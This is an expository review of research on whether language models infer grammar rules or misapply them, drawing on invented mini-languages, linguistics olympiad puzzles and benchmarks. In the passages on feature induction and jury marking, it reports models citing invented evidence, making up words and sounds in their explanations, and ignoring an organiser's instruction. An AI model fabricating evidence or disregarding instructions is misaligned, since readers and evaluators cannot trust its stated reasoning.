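A solver can mistranslate a sentence by missing a rule or by misapplying a known one, and a translation score doesn't distinguish the two. A correct translation also scores as a success even if the solver misunderstood the grammar. To find out which step fails, researchers have asked models to state rules without using them, or had a computer apply the rules instead.

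### Four ways to reach an answer

In Chickasaw, the right rule for sentences such as "The man loves the woman" and "I chase the cat" puts *-at* on the subject and *-ã* on the object. A wrong rule that also fits all seven example pairs puts *-at* on the first noun and *-ã* on the second. A slip here means giving the last noun the other ending.

| Rule | Application | The man loves the woman | I chase the cat |
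|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | Hattakat ihooã hollo (right) | Kowi'ã lhiyohlili (right) |
| right | slip | Hattakat ihooat hollo (wrong) | Kowi'at lhiyohlili (wrong) |
| wrong | right | Hattakat ihooã hollo (right) | Kowi'at lhiyohlili (wrong) |
| wrong | slip | Hattakat ihooat hollo (wrong) | Kowi'ã lhiyohlili (right) |

The wrong rule gives a perfect translation of the first sentence because the subject comes first. In the last row, two mistakes cancel out. Two of the four solvers get each question right and two get it wrong, so one answer can't identify the solver. The two answers together can, but only because the example allows one false rule and one kind of slip, while a real puzzle allows many of each. The same uncertainty affects the Komnzo results of 2026, where small models read verbs better than they wrote them.

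### Mini-languages with known rules

Researchers can check a solver's rules more easily if they have invented the language themselves. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught people a language of seven made-up words whose sentences mean rows of colored circles. Four words each stand for one color, and the other three are functions:

| Word | What it does | Example |
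|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the color before it three times | *dax fep* = red red red |
| blicket | puts the second color between two copies of the first | *wif blicket dax* = green red green |
| kiki | gives the meaning of the part after it, then that of the part before it | *dax kiki lug* = blue red |

Participants saw 14 examples. One color word, *zup*, appeared only on its own in these but was in every test question, so nobody could answer by copying. People got 84.3% of single-function questions right, and 76.0% of those that combined several functions. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or the practice stage, and overall accuracy with everyone included was 72.0%. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, got at most 2.5%. They had learned from the 14 examples alone, so their failure is as hard to interpret as that of the small Transformer in 2020.

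Many of the wrong answers followed a pattern. In about a quarter of all errors, people gave each word exactly one circle. In 23.3% of the errors on questions with *kiki*, people joined the two parts without reversing them. These people had probably applied a wrong rule correctly. But Lake and colleagues did not ask people to state their rules in this experiment, so they could only infer the rules from the answers.

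### Good rules, poorly applied

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a hundred versions of the same mini-language, each with new random words, 14 examples and ten questions. In one condition, GPT-4 answered the questions directly. In the other, it wrote grammar rules in a fixed notation, and a parser (a program that applies such rules mechanically) used them to work out the answers. The parser also tested the rules on the 14 examples and reported any failures so that GPT-4 could revise them.

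| How GPT-4 answered | Answers right | Versions with all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the examples | 61.7% | 0% |
| First set of rules, applied by the parser | 77.0% | 46% |
| Best rules after up to three rounds, applied by the parser | 93.3% | 85% |
| GPT-4 applying its own rules | 67.6% | 0% |

GPT-4 could therefore find rules that it could not reliably use. Asking it to think step by step while applying them did not help.

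Qiu and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 got some of the direct answers right without using the expected rules, because it didn't get all ten right in any version. This is weak evidence, because a solver that knew every rule but made independent slips, getting each answer right 61.7% of the time, would get all ten right in fewer than one in a hundred versions (0.617¹⁰ ≈ 0.008).

The parser gave more help than a calculator would, because its error reports contributed to the revised rules. The first set of rules is therefore a fairer measure of what GPT-4 could discover alone. Revision could also make a rule worse. In another task, which involved working out how one list of numbers turns into another, GPT-4 first proposed "remove the value 2", then changed this to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise 2. The new rule fit another example but was still wrong.

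### Letting code apply the rule

In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) had models write their rule as a program, which a computer then ran. One task was addition in an unfamiliar number base. A model might be given the example 76 + 76 = 174, which is true in base 8. Six plus six is twelve, or one eight and four, so the last digit is 4 and the solver carries 1. Seven plus seven plus the carried 1 is fifteen, or one eight and seven, which gives 174.

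A wrong base often gives a right answer, since 23 + 14 is 37 in every base from 8 up. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose sums whose results differ between the bases they tested. GPT-4's scores, in percent, were:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the base, sees no examples | 60.0 | 69.7 | 99.9 | 55.1 | 81.9 |
| Sees eight examples, answers directly | 25.5 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
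| Sees eight examples, writes a program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row shows that GPT-4 could find the base every time. The middle row is the usual kind of test, and on its own it would suggest that GPT-4 was bad at induction. Cheng and colleagues conclude that deduction is the harder step for language models.

Their other results do not support such a general conclusion. Claude 3 Sonnet got 71% of the base 8 sums right when given the base, but the program it wrote from examples got none right, so induction was the weak step for that model. The prompt also included the fact that the base was unknown, so the model only had to find a number. By contrast, a solver of the Chickasaw puzzle has to discover that nouns have endings before working out what the endings mean.

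Cheng and colleagues also invented versions of English with other word orders, such as "shirts sue hates" for "Sue hates shirts", and asked for the subject, verb and object. GPT-4 got everything right both when it was given the order and when it had to infer the order and write it down, so this task does not show whether inferring the rule or applying it is harder. The task may not require the rule at all, because the researchers avoided sentences like "Bob likes Anna", in which either person could be the subject. In "shirts sue hates", the meanings of the words are enough to identify Sue as the subject.

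*MatheMagic* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with altered arithmetic, finding that inducing a rule was harder than applying it. Most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. The researchers also checked each model's stated rule by comparing it with the true rule and by testing whether it reproduced the examples. Which step is harder seems to depend on the model and on how much of the rule the prompt gives away.

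### What later models have done

Lake and Baroni used the colored circles again in 2023 to test a Transformer trained on many small languages of this kind, and argued that it matched people's ability to recombine what they had learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same model and found that it performed poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training. The training included rules like "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". The model also made inconsistent errors on many problems similar to those it was trained on. The human participants had done the task without any such training.

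Researchers have mostly tested newer language models on other tasks. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), models act in simulated environments whose rules they have to discover. The best models, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded almost every time when given the rules in the prompt, but did much worse without them. This suggests that models had become much better at deduction since GPT-4 and that induction was now their weaker step, although they also had to decide what to try.

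*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests models in text games. GPT-5.4-mini often identified the right item or process when asked directly, but then failed to carry out the solution over several turns. Qwen 3.5 27B had the same trouble with rules about item properties, but with rules about procedures it did better when playing the game than when answering direct questions. Applying a rule can still be a separate difficulty from discovering it, at least for smaller models in long tasks.

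According to *Beyond Prediction* (2026), the 2025 study MIRAGE found that models often answer new examples correctly without being able to give the general rule. *Beyond Prediction* also cautions that earlier studies did not verify that their examples allowed only one rule, so a model's unexpected rule may have been as reasonable as the one the researchers had in mind.

### What invented languages gain and lose

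Researchers have more control over an invented language than over an olympiad puzzle. They know every rule, can use a program to check what a model writes, and can produce many versions with new words. Qiu and colleagues chose artificial tasks partly because a model was less likely to have seen them in training.

Although the words were new, all hundred versions of the mini-language used the same three functions, which Lake and colleagues had described in print in 2019. GPT-4's training data may have included that description, and Qiu and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out without inspecting the data. Respelled puzzles have the same limitation, because respelling leaves the grammar unchanged.

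Familiar output also helped GPT-4. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the color names in the output with made-up words, the share of puzzle versions that GPT-4's first set of rules solved completely fell from 46% to 38%, even though the rules to be discovered were as hard as before.

The mini-language's main drawback is its simplicity. It has seven words, no exceptions and no endings that change with the neighboring sound. A solver never has to find where a stem ends, which is much of the difficulty in real puzzles. A high score on the mini-language is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could work out Wembawemba suffixes.

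A low score can also mislead. Lake and colleagues deliberately gave their functions a word order that would be unnatural in English, and people's typical mistakes came from expectations that are sensible for real languages, such as things staying in the order in which the speaker mentions them. Expecting a natural language generally helps a solver with an olympiad puzzle, but it can cause errors in the mini-language.

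### Writing the rules down for someone else

*Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, July 2026) extended this kind of experiment to olympiad puzzles. In its method, Hourglass Reasoning, a model first reads the examples and writes down how to analyze them, along with working notes. In a fresh conversation, it uses these to write the rule, and the method then discards the notes. A fresh copy of the model turns the rule into a written plan, and another copy uses the plan to answer the questions. If the plan fails on the examples, the model can revise the rule up to five times.

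The last copy doesn't receive the earlier reasoning. It does receive some of the puzzle's examples along with the rule, so it could still answer partly by analogy.

Zhu tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 144 tasks derived from *Linguini*, excluding matching puzzles. The comparison method, Self-Refine, also had the model revise its rule, but without separating the stages. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single run and in at least one of five runs.

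| Method | GPT-5.5, single run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single run | GPT-5.5, any of five | Gemini 3.1 Pro, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 58.3 | 64.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Self-Refine | 25.0 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Hourglass | 46.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 79.9 |

In a single run, both models did best when they did not have to write a rule for another copy of the same model to use. Zhu's explanation is that putting a rule into words loses small but important details, and that each revision loses more. This is plausible for a linguistic puzzle. A solver who writes "objects take *-ã*" has stated the grammar correctly, but a reader also needs to know that *ihoo* means "woman".

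But the scoring could also have caused this drop. Before accepting an answer from Hourglass or Self-Refine, Zhu asked the model to supply the hidden answers to two examples, then to two others. A mistake on any of the four failed the run, even if the model answered the question correctly. The ordinary prompt had no check. A model that applied a perfect rule correctly nine times out of ten would get the four examples and the question all right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). GPT-5.5's loss of 12 points may therefore have come from applying rules unreliably rather than wording them poorly. Gemini lost only 1.5 points despite the check, so its written rules seem to have captured most of what it had inferred.

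Hourglass and Self-Refine underwent the same check, so their comparison is fairer. Hourglass scored more than 20 points higher with both models, which suggests it produced more usable rules. It also used more computing, at least in Zhu's tests on visual puzzles, where it needed two to three times as much text. Garnham and Shareghi had models write rules first within one conversation and likewise found no gain from a single attempt.

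A success on this check is more informative than an ordinary right answer because the same written rule had to work on several items. It is not proof, because the model had access to the hidden answers when it wrote the rule and could have just listed them in the rule.

### Naming a feature instead of translating

Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tried to test induction alone on natural languages in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*. A model reads sentences in an unnamed language alongside their English translations. It then answers a multiple-choice question about the grammar, such as whether a numeral comes before or after its noun, without having to translate anything. The answer key comes from Grambank, a database in which linguists have recorded grammatical features of 2,467 languages.

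The main test has 4,084 questions about 195 languages, covering 22 features that should be visible in ordinary sentences. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For comparison, always giving the most common answer in Grambank would get 60.5% right. With 128 sentences, the two open models scored as follows, in percent:

| What the model saw | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
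|---|---|---|
| Sentences with their translations | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Sentences without translations | 80.3 | 79.0 |
| Sentences with shuffled translations | 80.1 | 78.7 |

These scores are high, but the models did just as well when the translations belonged to other sentences, which should lower the score of a solver who works by matching sentences with their translations. The models had recognised the languages, and could name between 59% and 80% of them from only 16 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna got 82.6% from a language's name alone, and no amount of text raised its score by more than about a point.

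The models still quoted the sentences as evidence. In one shuffled test on Mískito, a language of Central America, Gemma correctly answered a question about plural marking but cited *niks munia*, which came from a recipe, as the translation of "issues". This invented evidence could not be detected from the score alone.

Zhang and colleagues then respelled the 127 languages whose Latin spelling allowed it. They replaced accents as well as letters, because swapping letters within a language's own alphabet keeps the same set of accented letters, which can identify the language, as *ł* and *ę* do for Polish. After that, Gemma recognised no language, Qwen at most one, and GPT-5.6 Luna 3% to 4%.

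Shuffling the translations now lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1. This drop does not establish that the models induced rules, because Zhang and colleagues found a second shortcut when they replaced English with 14 other languages, one at a time. The models tended to assume that the unknown language had the same grammar as the language of the translations. With Japanese translations, Gemma judged that the verb comes last in 74% of the languages where it does not, compared with 15% without translations. English translations worked well largely because English grammar gives the right answer to 62% of the questions.

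A last test used the 24 languages that none of the models could identify, which made respelling unnecessary. It had 3,775 questions covering all 195 Grambank features, and only Gemma and Qwen were tested. Always giving the most common answer would get 74.8% right, and neither model beat that with any amount of text. On the 952 questions where the most common answer is wrong, both models scored lower with 16 sentence pairs than with the language's name alone. Gemma fell from 41.0% to 36.7%, and Qwen from 46.6% to 35.5%.

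Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models are not ready to help linguists analyze undocumented languages. Their results support this conclusion well, but are weaker evidence that the models cannot infer rules. Nobody had checked that the sentences contained enough evidence for every feature, and without enough evidence, even a careful solver could score below a baseline that always gives the most common answer. For 15 of the 24 languages, they also report scores on the 22 features that are more visible, where both models scored about two points above that baseline. The open models ran without their extended reasoning mode, but switching it on for the respelled text did not raise their scores.

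### How this fits with a gold medal

This test included Gemma and Qwen, which scored far below medal level on the olympiad problems. It did not include Claude Opus 4.8, which reached a gold-medal score at the 2026 olympiad. So the two results do not contradict each other, and a stronger model might do much better at naming features.

The second shortcut cannot explain the medal either. A solver who uses English word order in Chickasaw puts the verb in the middle and loses the point. On a multiple-choice question about word order, the same assumption gives the right answer whenever the language resembles English. Translation into the puzzle language is the stricter test in this respect, even though it mixes induction with deduction.

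Gemma's results suggest another difference. In *DUET*, it got nearly half of the answers to respelled puzzles exactly right. It could hardly have done so by guessing common features or copying English grammar, so it must be capable of some induction. But puzzle authors choose examples that make the rules discoverable, such as the two Chickasaw sentences in which the dog and the cat change places. The sentences in the feature test come from general translation collections, where a solver has to find such contrasts, if there are any, among unrelated sentences.

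## Written explanations and human solvers

Contestants at a linguistics olympiad must translate the sentences and state the rules they found. According to the international contest's problem sheet, quoted in *LOBSTER*, even perfect answers will get a low mark without an explanation. Sánchez and colleagues report that the jurors for each problem write a marking scheme before the contest, with points for each question and separate points for each main rule. Contestants can state the rules in words they know from school, such as "consonant" and "suffix".

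Most automatic benchmarks score only the answers, so a solver with a false rule gets full marks whenever the rule happens to produce the right ones. In the Chickasaw puzzle, a solver who thinks that *-at* always goes on the first noun can still get all six answers right. If the solver has to write the rule down, a juror can check it against *Kowi'ã lhiyohlili* and see that it fails. A solver who assembled the answers from similar-looking strings should be unable to state rules that fit all the examples.

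A poor explanation is harder to interpret, because people follow many rules that they cannot state. English speakers pronounce the plural ending as "s" in *cats* and "z" in *dogs*, but few could say why. A solver may likewise have learned a rule without being able to explain it.

### What the jurors noticed

In 2026, members of the international olympiad's jury marked the work of five AI systems and noted how it differed from the papers they usually see. Three of the jurors also wrote about their general impressions.

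Gemini 3.6 Flash gave contradictory answers about the color terms of Yélî Dnye. In its answers to the earlier questions, the language forms nouns for objects by repeating color terms. The fourth question was about how the color terms are derived, and there Gemini gave the official analysis, in which some color terms come from repetition and others from a comparison. Sánchez and colleagues infer that the model could in principle find the right rules but had not done so for the other questions. The wording of the fourth question may have helped, though, because it implies that the color terms come from other words.

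None of the systems isolated *-a-*, a part of the Komnzo verb that appears in sentences about the non-recent past. The jurors cited this as an example of a broad pattern that the models missed but contestants sometimes find. Sánchez and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to generalise from sparse data. One missed verb part is weak evidence for that, especially since Claude Opus 4.8 got 16 of the 20 points for the problem and must have found most of the other rules.

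The models' explanations were also often more complicated than the contestants'. Two Komnzo verb forms, *nznästh* and *zwäsath*, contain the stem *-s-*. Gemini took the stem to be *-näs-*, which does not occur in *zwäsath*, so it added a rule that the *n* disappears after *w*. Gemini's analysis accounts for both words, but it needs a sound change that the official analysis does not. This is a mistake of induction, and a solver that only compared strings would have had no reason to propose a sound change.

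The weaker systems invented data. One listed a Yélî Dnye term for "completely black", apparently because the problem contains "black" and "completely white". On the Yup'ik problem, some answers had an impossible number of syllables, and some explanations mentioned sounds that the problem does not contain. The winner of the open competition called *th* in the Komnzo word *thafa* a suffix that marks the subject, although *th* is at the beginning of the word. These explanations are good evidence that the systems had not worked out the grammar.

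Other faults are harder to interpret. The winner wrote that the Iquito verb "typically" comes after the subject, though in the problem it always does. A solver that relied on frequency might well write "typically", but language models also hedge out of habit. Some models gave an example of a past verb and a future verb instead of naming the two suffixes. The jurors gave no marks for this, with good reason, because a solver can give an example without having separated the suffix from the stem. Models also described at length how they had reached their answers, which the olympiad tells contestants not to do. The organisers' prompt for the models outside the open competition also ruled out lengthy narration, so when those models did this they were ignoring an instruction, which is weak evidence about their linguistic analysis.

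Claude and Gemini used technical terms that few contestants would know, such as "iambic feet" (pairs of syllables with the stress on the second) for Yup'ik, but did not always use the terms consistently or finish the analysis. A model could have learned this term from general linguistics or from a description of Yup'ik. An explanation can therefore contain signs of outside knowledge that the answer does not.

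### One explanation for each question

How the organisers prompted the models may account for some of these differences. A contestant writes one explanation for a whole problem, but the organisers asked the models for a separate explanation with each of the 14 tasks. Contestants who changed their minds halfway through would normally correct what they had written earlier, but Gemini had no opportunity to do so.

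Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people tend to build one compact analysis of all the data, while models more often reason question by question. They mention the separate explanations as a cause of the contradictions, but asking for separate explanations could also have produced this difference between people and models. A fairer comparison would have given each model the whole problem at once and asked for one set of rules. The contradictions still show that the models' analysis was unstable, since Gemini derived different rules from the same data.

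The problem is worse for the combination of four medium-sized models, because the explanations for a single puzzle could come from different models and nothing ensured that they were consistent. On Komnzo, this combination averaged 50% on exact match, but the jury gave it only 5.5 points out of 20. Missing or inconsistent rules probably explain part of that gap, although the jury also weights the questions differently.

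### Marking explanations by program

A jury can mark only a few systems, so researchers have tried to automate the marking. *LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 96 problems from the international olympiads of 2003 to 2024. The official solutions give answers and some rules but no steps, so Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to write step-by-step solutions. Seven experts and three olympiad contestants then corrected these.

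Lian and colleagues proposed comparing a model's reasoning with these corrected steps, using measures such as whether each step is valid and whether the model notices its own contradictions. They tried this on a single problem from 2004, about headlines of the form "X threatens Y". The solution depends on whether the things named are desirable, but the model proposed that some headlines reverse cause and effect. Another language model, acting as judge, scored this reasoning 1 or 2 on every measure. Lian and colleagues left the other problems for later because the method needs so much human work. *LOBSTER*, the later version of the benchmark, includes the corrected steps for reference but does not use them in scoring.

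Both versions score the final explanation. The researchers broke each official solution into a checklist of rules, and a language model counts how many of them the explanation states correctly. Answers and rules each make up half of the total score. In the first version, on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.381 and OpenAI's o4-mini 0.193. When the two models revised each other's solutions over six rounds and Gemini wrote the last one, the score was 0.459. These were single runs, and two more runs of Gemini under equivalent conditions gave 0.353 and 0.410, so small differences mean little. *LOBSTER* averaged five runs and confirmed that extra rounds of revision help. Giving a model a reference grammar of the puzzle language made no significant difference, perhaps because grammars often use a different spelling or describe another dialect.

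The answer and explanation scores had a correlation of 0.501, so either one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.501² ≈ 0.25). We would expect a stronger correlation if every right answer came from rules the model could state. But mistakes by the grading model would also weaken the correlation, as would rules a model found but left out of its explanation. As described, the checklist has no penalty for false rules, so a model could gain marks by listing many guesses. The problems and their official solutions are also on the web, so a model could have memorised the rules along with the answers.

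The weight given to the explanation can also change which solver ranks higher. Stefanova and Georgiev (2026), in *Evaluating Systematic Linguistic Reasoning in Large Language Models via Linguistics Olympiad Problems*, propose that experts rate the reasoning from 0 to 1 and that this rating count for 30% of the score. They have not tested any models this way. Under their formula, a solver with every answer right and no valid reasoning would score 0.70, while one with perfect reasoning and half the answers right would score 0.65 (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1). With the equal weights of *LOBSTER*, the same two solvers would score 0.50 and 0.75, so the second would rank higher.

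### Explanations and the process behind the answer

A model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer. The prompt in the 2026 test asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so when a model answered directly, writing the explanation could not have helped it find the answer. Reasoning models such as Claude Opus 4.8 work through the problem before writing either part, and their explanations may summarise that work. The jury could not check this, because Anthropic and Google do not disclose their models' reasoning.

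A good explanation of the Komnzo problem is evidence of induction even if the model did not use its stated rules to translate. Nobody had published the problem, so a model that stated rules fitting the data must have inferred them from the examples, unless it already knew some Komnzo grammar.

Researchers can get closer to a model's process by reading its reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers. Khouja and colleagues tried to have language models check the traces from LingOly-TOO, but these models missed real errors and reported errors that were not there. They therefore read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces by hand for two problems, picked at random from those it had solved in every respelling, and reported signs of sound reasoning. In one trace, the model noted that the prefix *si-* seemed to go with "they", which is the kind of step a student would take.

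This reading shows that the model could infer rules, but two problems are too few to estimate how often it did. Choosing problems that the model always solved also favors traces with sound reasoning. The automatic check's failure is also a reason for caution about *LOBSTER*, although comparing an explanation with a list of correct rules is easier than finding a mistake in a long trace.

A trace may also be incomplete or misleading. Stefanova and Georgiev would count any mention of outside linguistic facts as a violation, on the grounds that the puzzle contains everything needed. But a model can mention a language family and then solve the problem from the examples, or use outside knowledge without mentioning it. Stefanova and Georgiev accept that even expert markers will not always be able to tell reasoning from sophisticated pattern matching.

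### Whether the same rules are hard for everyone

Sánchez and colleagues used the marking schemes to compare people and models rule by rule, calculating the share of contestants and of AI systems that earned the mark for each item. The two sets of figures had a rank correlation of 0.57, so rules that few contestants found were often found by few systems too. However, Komnzo seemed easier for the models and Iquito for the contestants. The jurors also noticed that models and contestants tended to describe the rules in the same order, for instance starting with word order in Komnzo.

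The correlation is rough because, with five systems, the share for any rule can take only six values. Two of the systems also scored almost nothing, so the result depends mostly on the other three.

Sánchez and colleagues conclude that some of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever the solver is. This is plausible, but it does not mean that people and models reason alike. In the Chickasaw puzzle, only one example contains *sa-*, so any solver, even one that merely compares strings, has less evidence for its meaning than for word order. Likewise, the shared order of description may come from published solutions, which both contestants and models could have learned from.

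Differences in what people and models find hard are more informative. In the trial with respelled puzzles, people and models lost the most points on different problems. The UK results that Majmudar and Filatova collected are mixed. On Advanced puzzles, students and OpenAI's o1 ranked the six topics almost identically. Both did worst on number systems (students 18%, o1 26%) and next worst on word meaning (students 31%, o1 53%). On the harder Round 2 puzzles, word meaning was o1's best topic, at 58%, but the students' fourth best, at 33%. Students scored 16% on number systems and o1 scored 50%, though there were only two such puzzles. Solvers who worked in the same way should not diverge like this, but with so few puzzles per topic, the differences could be due to chance.

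### Average students and experts

Majmudar and Filatova conclude that language models outperform people on most types of puzzle, except those on writing systems and those in understudied languages. Both exceptions need qualifying. On writing systems, o1 was ahead of the students by 8 points at the easiest level and 4 points at the next. It was behind by 4 and 5 points at the following two levels, and fell far behind only on the five hardest puzzles. The evidence on understudied languages consists of a few puzzles, several of which o1 had not really attempted. This exception may no longer hold for newer models, given how well Claude Opus 4.8 did on Sakurabiat.

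The people in this comparison are also average contestants, many of whom may never have trained for an olympiad. Majmudar and colleagues asked two experienced high-school solvers to work on UK puzzles that they had not seen before. They used 16 Rosetta Stone puzzles and the matching puzzles made from them, which they call Match-Up puzzles. Neither solver saw both versions of the same puzzle. The table gives the average scores, in percent:

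| | Rosetta Stone | Match-Up |
|---|---|---|
| UK contestants | 49 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 71 |
| Experienced solvers | 92 | 87 |

On the Rosetta Stone puzzles, both 2025 models scored far above the average contestant but below the experienced solvers. These differences are approximate because the experienced solvers' scores come from only two students and the contestants' averages sometimes include additional questions.

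### All or nothing

On the Match-Up versions, both the experienced solvers and the models tended to get everything right or everything wrong. The pattern is clearest in another 14 pairs of puzzles, which Majmudar and colleagues gave only to the two models. These are the results of the 28 attempts in each format:

| | Rosetta Stone | Match-Up |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 5 | 16 |
| Partly right | 23 | 6 |
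| Nothing right | 0 | 6 |

Majmudar and colleagues suggest that matching requires a distinct type of linguistic reasoning, but the format could produce much of the all-or-nothing pattern in the scores. Nobody can get exactly one pair wrong, because a misplaced translation always displaces another. A solver with most of the pairs can find the rest by elimination, and more than a third of random matchings get no pair right. The researchers also gave zero to any answer in perfect alphabetical order. People and models share the all-or-nothing pattern, but for these reasons it is weak evidence that they solve the puzzles in the same way.

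The human solvers and the models also failed on different puzzles. On two of the easier puzzles, about syntax and meaning, the experienced solvers matched everything correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 18.5% and Gemini 16%. On a harder puzzle about word structure, both models scored above 90% in the Rosetta Stone format, which supplies the pairs, but only 29% and 0% when they had to find the pairs themselves. A high score in the Rosetta Stone format therefore does not show that a model could have found the pairs.

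In interviews afterwards, the two students said they had approached the matching puzzles by pairing long sentences with long translations, counting repeated strings to see which English word occurred equally often, and looking for names, such as *Meeri* for "Mary" in Gilbertese. Expert solvers use these surface patterns to get started. Length is not a reliable guide, so a solver still has to check that a guessed pair fits the rest of the data. Such a cue in a model's reasoning is therefore a sign that the model failed to reason only if it accepted the guess without checking it.
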